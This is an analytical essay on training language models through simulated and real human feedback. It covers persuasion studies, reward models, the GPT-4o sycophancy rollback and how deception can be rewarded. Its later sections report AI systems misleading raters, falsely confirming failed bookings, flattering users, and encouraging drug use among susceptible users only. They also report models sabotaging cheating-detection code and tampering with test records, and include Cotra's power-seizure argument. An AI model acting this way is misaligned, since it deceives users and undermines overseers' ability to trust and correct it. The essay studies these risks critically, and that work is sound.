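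Role-play can be useful too. *CollabLLM* (2025) trained an assistant with simulated conversations, scoring each reply by how the conversation was likely to continue. In a test with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher than with conventionally trained assistants, and people needed 10.4 per cent less time.

Fine-tuned simulators did best in Suh and colleagues' experiment and worst in Zhou and colleagues', although one of the simulators in the second experiment, UserLM, was also trained on WildChat. The tasks may explain the difference. A customer-service simulator has to keep to a detailed script, and Zhou and colleagues think that the fine-tuned models, most of them small, were bad at following instructions. Suh and colleagues' simulator only had to ask a chatbot for help, which it had been trained to do. If so, human data is most useful when it comes from the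 kind of conversation that the model will have.

### Persuading simulated listeners

Several teams have used the same method to train persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model argued for a claim over three rounds, and a listener played by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stated its position on a seven-point scale. The reward was the shift in that position. Training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The average shift also rose with two listeners not used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67 points with a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.87 with a Qwen model.

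Changing the simulated listener affected the results far more than training the persuader did. Before any training, the same model moved the Mistral listener more than six times as far as the Llama one, so the two can't both be realistic stand-ins for the same population. The 45 people in the study only judged whether the Llama listener's reactions were reasonable, and nobody tried to persuade them.

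Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, made the differences between listeners deliberate. They turned trial records from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, into a game in which one model is the prosecutor and another is the court. Some of the listeners follow a formula from economics,

odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds before)^α.

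The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. When α and β both equal 1, the listener follows Bayes' rule, the standard of perfect reasoning. Lower values of β describe people who underreact to evidence. If the odds start out even and a witness's statement is four times as likely under guilt, a perfect reasoner moves to 80 per cent, but a listener with a β of 0.5 moves only to 67 per cent. Other listeners cling to what they already believe. Nobody tested these prosecutors on people either, but those that had practised on a mixture of listeners changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than those that had practised only on perfect reasoners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini.

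*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its simulated listener has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of being pushed, or mixed feelings. The listener has instructions to resist more when the persuader repeats an argument or applies pressure. The persuader, a 4-billion-parameter model, has to find out which kind of resistance it faces, in situations ranging from health care to personal relationships. It gains 3 points if the listener accepts the proposal and 1 if the listener accepts with a condition. It loses 1 point if the listener is still undecided at the end and 3 if the listener rejects the proposal. A judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for strategy.

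The persuader also gets a reward after each turn, based on information that no human listener could supply. The researchers copy the conversation and ask the listener in the copy three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. They measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no", discard the copy, and reward the persuader for any improvement since the last turn. The persuader never sees the questions, and they don't affect the conversation. With real people, a persuader usually learns only whether the whole conversation worked.

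In 120 new scenarios, the trained model won full acceptance 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 35.8 per cent for a version trained without the turn-by-turn reward. The trained model also outperformed the untrained ones with two unfamiliar listeners, winning full acceptance 75 per cent of the time from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 per cent of the time from Claude Haiku 4.5. Without being told to, it had learned to begin by asking about the listener's concerns, which it did in about 80 per cent of its opening messages, and then to offer a concrete plan and ask for a commitment, much as good salespeople do.

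This is strong evidence that a small model can learn a persuasive strategy from simulated listeners, and that the strategy doesn't depend on the quirks of one listener. It is weaker evidence that the strategy would work on people, because all the listeners were language models, which were trained on much of the same text and may share the same weaknesses. Liu and colleagues say that transfer to humans remains an open question.

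There is some direct evidence that ordinary chatbots playing a listener react differently from people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade people and asked them after every message how much they agreed. About half barely changed their answers. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then went part of the way back. A judge model rated how human-like the reactions were, giving people 80 out of 100 and the chatbots about 64. A simulated listener that kept an explicit record of several related beliefs, and updated them after each argument, scored 81.

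The ordinary chatbot was also too easily moved by a naive persuader. It shifted about 8 points towards the persuader's position on a 100-point scale, while the listener with explicit beliefs shifted 7 points away. Moore and colleagues found that which of several leading models looked most persuasive depended on the listener. Training against the ordinary chatbot could therefore reward clumsy arguments that would put real people off. But the human-likeness scores came from another model, which is a weaker test than trying a trained persuader on people.

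### How much human data a simulator needs

Data for simulating people who make ordinary requests to a chatbot already exists. The WildChat dataset is free, and chatbot companies hold much larger collections. The sceptical argument that accurate simulation requires missing data therefore doesn't apply to these requests. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter simulator trained on human conversations and on 13 typical habits of real users. In eight kinds of task, agents that practised with this simulator did better than agents that practised with the much more capable GPT-5.5, when tested on nine simulated users new to both.

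Where data is scarcer, a few hundred conversations may be enough to improve a simulator. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) started from the 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates personas, and kept the versions whose simulated customers were as varied as the real ones and hard to tell from them. The personas included a distracted commuter and a customer who gives out one detail at a time. Human judges took these simulated customers for people 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for real people and 46.5 per cent for the original simulator.

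Then 36 real people held 239 chats with two agents, one trained partly on conversations with the new customers and the other only with the original simulator. The first agent completed 36.4 per cent of tasks and the second 29.5 per cent. The first also took actions the customer didn't want in fewer chats (10.2 against 18.6 per cent). If the chats were split evenly, the margin of error on the difference in completed tasks is about 12 points, so that gain could be luck. At ten minutes each and the £12 an hour assumed earlier for ordinary online workers, the 495 human conversations used as data would cost about £1,000.

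The claim that people can't be simulated cheaply is too strong for everyday conversations. Lee's narrower objection, that a simulator needs real data to check it against, has held up much better. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the role-playing chatbot required no human data, and the assistant trained with it learned nothing that people valued, even though the assistant's reward rose by 20 points.

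For persuasion and bargaining, the claim is still untested. None of the three persuasion-training studies tried its trained model on a person, so they can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real people. The existing archives are also less suitable, since most people in WildChat wanted the chatbot's help and had little reason to distrust it. A simulator of a wary house buyer would have to be trained on conversations with wary house buyers, and companies that already sell to them are the most likely to have recorded those conversations.

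## Feedback from real people

Feedback from real house buyers avoids the risk that a simulated buyer will behave unlike any real one. But reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a training run can include millions of attempts, far more than a developer could pay people to read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model to predict the rest.

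### From a few judgments to unlimited practice

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed that simulated robots and programs playing Atari video games could learn from a small amount of human feedback. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the learners then practised to raise the score it gave them. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the learners did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a scoring formula.

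The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores have to explain people's choices through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

An answer's chance of winning is the logistic function of its score minus the other answer's score. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the chances.

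Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel. Reply A apologises and gives a new delivery date, while reply B quotes the company's terms. The reward model initially scores them 0.2 and 0.5, which gives a 43 per cent chance that a rater will prefer A. The rater picks A. The model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, which comes to 0.85. Training reduces this penalty by raising A's score and lowering B's. If the scores become 1.1 and −0.3, A's chance rises to 80 per cent and the penalty falls to 0.22. After thousands of such comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no rater has read, as often as training requires.

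These scores are only predictions, and a model that trains on them for long enough will find answers that the reward model overrates, just as it can exploit a simulated user. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by using one reward model as a stand-in for people and training other reward models on its judgments. As a model was optimised against those other reward models, the stand-in's score for its answers rose and then fell. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced a forerunner of ChatGPT, limits the problem with a penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour, much like the anchor in Diplomacy. Christiano and colleagues instead kept asking people about the learner's latest behaviour to correct the reward model's errors.

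Raters can teach whatever they can recognise in the text, including much ordinary tact, such as apologising, matching the tone of a message and asking before assuming. They can't teach effects on other people, because they don't see them. A rater can say whether a sales pitch sounds convincing, but never learns whether the customer bought anything. Raters who see only one reply at a time also can't reward a dull question for saving the deal several minutes later. Training may also reward replies that fool the rater.

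Raters also disagree. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling their choices doesn't reveal a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on who the raters were and how the developer combined their votes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimated from the past conversations of 5,000 ChatGPT users that 49.9 per cent preferred full answers and 36.0 per cent concise ones. A reward model that can't tell these users apart would score full answers slightly higher, and a model trained to get the highest score would then give everybody full answers. Training with a reward model can teach it to adjust to each user only if the reward model also receives information about that user.

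### A reward model for persuasion

A reward model can learn from a conversation's effect on the listener instead of from a rater's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues built one for their 2025 study of political persuasion, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. The model argued for a set position, using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or working from home.

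To train the reward model, the researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and made partial copies of each, one ending after every turn. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each partial copy how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and how the person would rate the conversation, which helped to stop it memorising the examples. In the later experiments, the persuading model generated 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the person saw only the one that the reward model predicted would work best. The persuading model's parameters didn't change.

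The table compares this with the other methods in the study. The starting point is the persuasive effect without the change in question.

| Change | Starting point (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Reward model, developers' models | 9.8 | +0.63 |
| Copying the most persuasive dialogues | 7.3 | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 10.6 | +1.59 |
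| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 8.5 | +0.43 |

The reward model made the open models about a third more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. This is direct evidence that feedback from real people can teach persuasion, and that tens of thousands of conversations are enough for a measurable gain.

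The gain for developers' models was smaller, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. Suppose the true effects of 12 replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with those effects. The chosen reply then beats the average reply by about 1.63 × ρ × s. Halving the variation in replies (s) would halve the gain. Writing 20 replies instead of 12 would only raise the 1.63 to 1.87.

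Copying probably failed because the researchers could not easily tell good persuasion from a persuadable listener. They predicted each person's final opinion from their first opinion, their background and the issue, then selected the quarter of conversations that most exceeded the prediction. After some filtering, the models had 9,270 dialogues to imitate. Suppose opinion changes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points because of differences between listeners, and only 2 points because of differences in conversation quality. In the selected quarter, opinions would move about 25 points further than predicted, but the conversations themselves would be only 0.25 points better than average. This figure is close to the measured 0.26 by coincidence, because the numbers in the example are made up. The reward model faced the same noise, but it also learned from the failures and could reject a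 weak reply at every turn.

Another experiment had the opposite result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments, in which one had changed people's minds more than the other, added only 0.03, which could be chance. But the model had previously learned to write like conspiracy websites, so it had a lot to gain from imitating ordinary arguments, and the pairs came from the collection it had just imitated. The texts were also fixed, so the model couldn't adjust them to a reader's response. The experiment shows that imitation can help a poor persuader, but it is a weak test of learning from feedback.

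Conversations held by a model also avoid much of the bias in archives of human negotiations, where the speaker's reasons are often missing. The developer can record everything the model is reacting to, because all of it is in the model's input. Hackenburg and colleagues also assigned the strategies at random and gave the reward model the personal information that the persuading models had seen, so their records were much closer to experimental data than ordinary transcripts are.

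The study also found ways to make models more persuasive without feedback on persuasion. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked about as well as the reward model did for open models, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI describes its updates in this period as changes to personality and helpfulness, so the extra persuasiveness may have been a by-product.

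More persuasive models were often less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models, although nothing in its training favoured false claims. Telling a large Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making more claims and not the cause of the persuasion. With the most effective combination of model, instructions and training, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

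The figures for the reward model may understate what such feedback can do. The model chose only between replies that followed the same strategy, so it could not switch from storytelling to evidence when a listener seemed bored. The researchers also ran the process only once and did not use the improved conversations to train a better reward model. The comparison with expert human persuaders came only in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 trials.

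### Learning from users after release

A chatbot company doesn't have to recruit anyone. A hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day would collect 56,283 of them in about eight minutes. The sceptical premise that people are costly to practise on therefore doesn't hold for a company with a popular product, but the company often lacks a clear result for each conversation.

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI tests new versions of its models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side comparisons of answers, and patterns of use. Votes show whether users were pleased, and patterns of use show whether they stayed or came back, but neither shows whether they changed their minds. These signals are better suited to teaching a model to please people or keep them using it than to teaching it to persuade them.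 Shops and charities can measure persuasion itself, because their chatbots can record whether someone bought something or donated.

Users also give feedback in what they write. Jin and colleagues used a model to sort the messages in WildChat, the public archive of chatbot conversations. In conversations of more than one turn, 26.5 per cent of users' messages repeated a request with some correction or complaint, and only 1.25 per cent expressed praise. After the fifth turn, corrections and complaints made up 83 per cent.

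The researchers used these messages to train a small Llama model in two ways. In one, the model rewrote an answer to address the user's complaint, and training made the rewrite more likely than the original. In the other, the model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model used a summary of the user's past preferences to pick the best and worst for training. Compared with the alternative methods, both made answers more personal and better at following instructions, and a study with human judges had results in the same direction.

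This method still fell short of learning on the job. To avoid training on OpenAI's output, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers in the records with answers from Llama. The users had complained about answers that the new model never gave, and no user replied to the model after it had improved.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found such feedback less useful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, they trained models on the content of users' complaints as well as on the fact that they had complained, which helped with short test questions but not with longer and more complex ones. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simpler system that looks for keywords in the user's next message. If he repeats his preferences or sounds dissatisfied, the last answer gets a low reward, and if he carries on, it gets a higher one. The system then adjusts its picture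 of that user, which determines which stored preferences it consults. But a user may also carry on because he has given up on getting what he wanted, so the lack of a complaint is an unreliable sign of satisfaction.

An agent can also learn by asking people questions. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned about the contents of pictures by asking questions on a photo-sharing network, where it interacted with hundreds of thousands of people. They compare ordinary training to locking the learner alone in a room with a stack of books. The agent's aim was to learn about images, but getting people to answer was part of the task, because strangers can ignore a question and the agent then learns nothing about the picture. Practice with the public on this scale was possible years before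 today's chatbots.

The best-known case of learning from users went wrong. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update trained partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

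Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations had looked good, and the users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The episode suggests that users' votes can change a model's social behaviour quickly and in a direction nobody chose. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so the effect of the votes is hard to separate. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Flattery is also among the easiest social skills to learn from votes, because the user who enjoys it votes within seconds.

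### Why more users don't replace more rounds

A company can hold a million conversations at once, but it has to wait for their results before it can learn from them. A year allows 52,560 successive rounds if the result is known after ten minutes, but only two if it takes six months. Many important social outcomes are slow to appear, such as whether a customer renews a contract, whether a new employee still thinks her salary is fair, or whether an ally keeps a promise.

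If a new group of conversations starts every week, results will arrive weekly after the first six months, but they will always reflect how the model behaved six months earlier.

Successive rounds of testing matter because each can build on the last. Suppose a developer tests different ways of conducting a negotiation, whose true effects follow a bell curve, and can measure each effect perfectly. The best one becomes the starting point for the next round, and the new variants differ from it as widely as the old ones differed from each other.

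| Plan | Variants tested | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 100 variants | 100 | 2.5 |
| Ten rounds of 10 variants | 100 | 15.4 |
| Two rounds of a million variants | 2 million | 9.7 |

In the table, ten small rounds produce a larger gain than two enormous ones. Real gains would shrink as the good ideas ran out, so the advantage of extra rounds would be smaller than the table shows. But the table also overstates the gains from the enormous rounds, because in practice measuring each variant would take thousands of conversations.

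Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found similar diminishing returns when they gave reward models more data. Under their assumptions, the most that a model can gain from M comparisons is

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is how much the quality of answers varies, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request, and K limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour. If K is large enough not to matter, the gain grows roughly with √log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent.

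Their experiments covered that range, and the formula fitted the results closely. A straight line fitted badly, but a curve based on log M without the square root did nearly as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain. The judge in these experiments was a 70-billion-parameter model, and Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences. The rule also assumes that the developer collects all the comparisons in advance. It doesn't describe what happens when people judge the improved model's answers and training starts again, which is when extra rounds would help.

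Companies run far fewer rounds of feedback than they could, even when feedback is fast. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, each after its own training and tests. A reward model allows a lot of practice between updates, but that practice relies on old judgments until people use the next version. A company could automate the whole loop and run it much faster if it skipped the checks, although the checks didn't stop the April update.

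The speed limit that Narayanan and Kapoor propose is therefore most convincing for skills whose results take months to appear. But people can become skilled even with few rounds of feedback. A diplomat who must wait six months to see whether an agreement works gets 80 successive rounds in a 40-year career, so much of what she knows must come from reading, colleagues and faster kinds of feedback. A model can use those sources too, and unlike her, it can learn from thousands of negotiations in each round.

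### Early signs of late outcomes

When an outcome is slow to arrive, the usual solution is to train on an early sign of it, called a proxy. The persuasion reward model does this within a conversation by predicting the final result after each turn. Liu and colleagues also use a proxy when they train a persuader on simulated listeners. They reward the persuader whenever a copy of the listener reports being more open to the proposal, and they found that these reports predicted well whether the listener would eventually agree. For an outcome that takes months, such as a customer's renewal, a seller might use a friendly reply after the first week as the proxy.

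A proxy can exaggerate an effect and still be useful. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. If every argument faded at the same rate, the one with the largest immediate effect would also have the largest lasting effect, and a developer could train on the immediate one. But if arguments fade at different rates, their ranking can change. For example, an alarming story might move people by 12 points but keep only a quarter of its effect, while a dry explanation moves them by 8 points and keeps 60 per cent. After a month, the story's effect would be 3 points and the explanation's 4.8, but training on the immediate effect would favour the story.

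Agreement can mislead in the same way, because people say yes and then change their minds. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trained a model to ask simulated people for donations. The model's reward depended on whether the person intended to give, whether they donated and whether they changed their mind. Including changes of mind reduced the number of donors who agreed and then withdrew. This shows that a model can learn to avoid agreement that doesn't last if the reward counts what happens afterwards, but not how often real donors withdraw.

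The withdrawn GPT-4o update is a real example of a misleading proxy. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer accurately records how the user felt at that moment, but it is weak evidence of whether they will still trust the model's advice a month later.

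Training can also make a proxy stop working. Suppose customers who thank the seller are more likely to keep what they bought, because a good match between customer and product causes both. A model rewarded for thanks may learn to compliment customers instead of finding them good matches, if compliments produce thanks more easily. Customers will then thank it more often but return just as many goods. The company could not have predicted this from its records from before training, because nobody was trying to get thanks when it collected them.

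The only sure way to catch this is to keep measuring the late outcome and compare it with the proxy for each new version of the model. If the proxy takes ten minutes to measure and the outcome takes six months, developers could run more than 26,000 rounds of training before the first comparison. OpenAI caught the fault in GPT-4o within days because users could see the flattery. A model that slowly made its users more dependent on it, or less willing to trust it, could keep getting good votes for months.

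## Where deception could get its training signal

If a model can keep getting good votes while failing its users, votes can also reward it for misleading them. The sceptical argument, that training contains no signal for deception because no developer sets it as a task, does not account for this.

Deception gets a training signal wherever someone's false belief raises the score, even if no developer meant to reward it, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. That person could be a grader marking the model's work, a user clicking thumbs-up or an opponent in a game of hidden identities. The signal might make a model more willing to deceive without making it better at it, or the reverse, and few experiments measure both.

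### Graders who can be fooled

Suppose a model knows the right answer to half the questions it gets, and graders accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. If each accepted answer scores 1 point, the model averages 0.65 points per question. If it learned more of the subject and got 70 per cent of the questions right, it would average 0.75. If it learned instead to argue so well for its wrong answers that graders accepted 70 per cent of them, it would average 0.80 without getting any more questions right. It would then have less to gain from learning the subject, since a right answer would score on average only 0.2 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.5 before.

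A model like this may not detect when it is wrong, in which case it is convincing but not deceptive. Training rewards willingness to deceive when the model could tell the truth but a falsehood scores better. For example, a coding agent that has failed to fix a program might score 0.3 for admitting this, 1 for a false claim of success that the grader believes, and −1 for one that the grader catches. Lying then scores better on average than honesty unless graders catch at least 35 per cent of the lies. If they catch 60 per cent of clumsy lies and 10 per cent of careful ones, a clumsy lie averages −0.2 and a careful one 0.8. Training then discourages clumsy lies but still rewards careful ones more than honesty.

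Ajeya Cotra builds a larger argument on this in the podcast interview *Introduction and AI Risks Overview*, using an imagined model called Alex. A company trains Alex until it understands the world broadly, including the people who rate its work. Raters make mistakes, and wherever they do, a model that aims for a high rating will outscore one that aims to be honest. Cotra argues that Alex would therefore end up pursuing as much reward as possible or some other long-term goal, which could eventually give it a reason to seize power from the people in charge.

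Paul Christiano, who helped to invent training on human feedback, gave a similar warning in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wiblin's summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) is that training produces models that want high scores and that increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of Christiano's examples, in which AI agents taking a computer security test tampered with records and attacked an outside company's platform to get a good mark. This is evidence of willingness to cheat, but weaker evidence of skill at deceiving people, because breaking into a computer system doesn't require convincing anyone of something false.

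The inference from rewarded behaviour to a goal is the most disputable part of both arguments. A narrow habit of sounding confident about hard questions would earn the same reward as a general desire to please graders, and would be much less dangerous.

### Raters misled by ordinary training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained on human judgments of either similar arguments or general chatbot replies. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each one. A pilot study had shown that people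 check code in a similar way.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
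| Questions | General chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were correct hardly more often. The question-answering models had learned to invent authoritative statistics and to stop contradicting themselves mid-argument. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the tests the students thought of, even when it failed others. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's and still made more mistakes.

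The reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

This is good evidence that imperfect grading can teach a model to mislead real people without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence that the models were willing to deceive, because they may in some sense have believed their wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found a result consistent with this when they tested a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models. Either the models did not represent their answers as false, or the detector was looking for the wrong signs.

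The judges were also short of time and could not question the model. A follow-up question might expose a lie that a judge would miss in three minutes of reading.

### Whether cheating spreads

Training can produce more than narrow habits, and a model that learns to fool one kind of grader can start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

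The same study found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable eliminated most of the other misbehaviour, although the model cheated as much as before. This complicates Cotra's account, because the wording should not have mattered so much if the reward alone had given the model a general desire for high scores. A more likely explanation is that the model had learned from its pretraining text that people who break rules by cheating tend to be dishonest in other ways too, and that it stopped making this association when cheating was allowed.

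Dishonesty can therefore spread beyond the task that rewarded it, though it doesn't have to. In this experiment, the model became more willing to act dishonestly on other tasks. Sabotaging code takes programming skill, and the experiment did not measure whether the model had become better at getting a person to believe something false.

### Users who reward a lie

Users' approval gives a more direct signal than a grader's marks, because the person giving the reward is also the person the model could deceive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. The main chatbot was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. In each round, it replied to the simulated users, a second model decided whether they would give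 a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use and approved of replies that encouraged them, so the chatbot learned to give such replies. This behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the safety training discouraged it.

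In the version of the drug-use setting with mixed users, most users disapproved of harmful encouragement, and as few as 2 per cent were susceptible and rewarded it. The chatbot still learned to recognise them from what it knew about each user. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and behaved well with everyone else.

Suppose, for example, that ordinary users score good advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.2, while susceptible users score good advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9.

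| Policy | Average reward with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.214 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 0.802 |

Targeting susceptible users adds just 0.012 to the average reward, so a developer watching the average would barely notice it. But a model that can tell them from ordinary users earns much more reward in conversations with susceptible users and loses none with the rest. At a service with 10 million conversations a day, 2 per cent would be 200,000 conversations.

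The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about successful bookings but talked more users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. The harmful behaviour did spread between related situations, and often between quite different ones, so the tests may have missed it because they contained the wrong questions.

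The study shows that a model will find and use a lie that the feedback rewards, but it leaves open the most important question about skill, which is whether a model can invent a lie that a doubtful person would believe. The researchers' instructions determined how a simulated user would react, and a second language model filled in the details. In the booking setting, the user had no way to discover the lie before rating the conversation. A real customer would discover it when no confirmation email arrived, or later at the airport.

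It also doesn't show how many real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority to do so. That seems right for flattery, since OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that was trained partly on users' votes and flattered them. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings, in which people feel good after taking harmful advice and rate the chatbot highly, is unrealistic. They had no ethical way to repeat the experiment on real people with drug problems.

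### Games that reward hiding

In a hidden-role game, deception is part of the task, and the rules determine whether it worked. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves know each other but pretend to be villagers. They kill someone each night, and each day the survivors talk and then vote to execute one player. The villagers win if they get rid of both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the survivors.

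*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Werewolves and two similar games. The model first learned to imitate the turns of three stronger models in 292 games that they had won. It then trained by reinforcement learning, playing against Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google. The main reward was for winning, and nobody scored the model's remarks. The paper tested the model on those three games and three new ones, against both Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training.

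| Role | Opponent | Wins before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Gemma (used in training) | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding | Qwen3.8 (unseen) | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Detecting | Gemma (used in training) | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Detecting | Qwen3.8 (unseen) | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |

Practice made the model 22 points better at hiding from Gemma but not measurably better at hiding from Qwen3.8. Each figure comes from 360 games, so the difference between two figures has a margin of error of about 7 points. The model may have improved slightly against Qwen3.8, but by far less than it did against Gemma. Its gains as a detector carried over almost completely.

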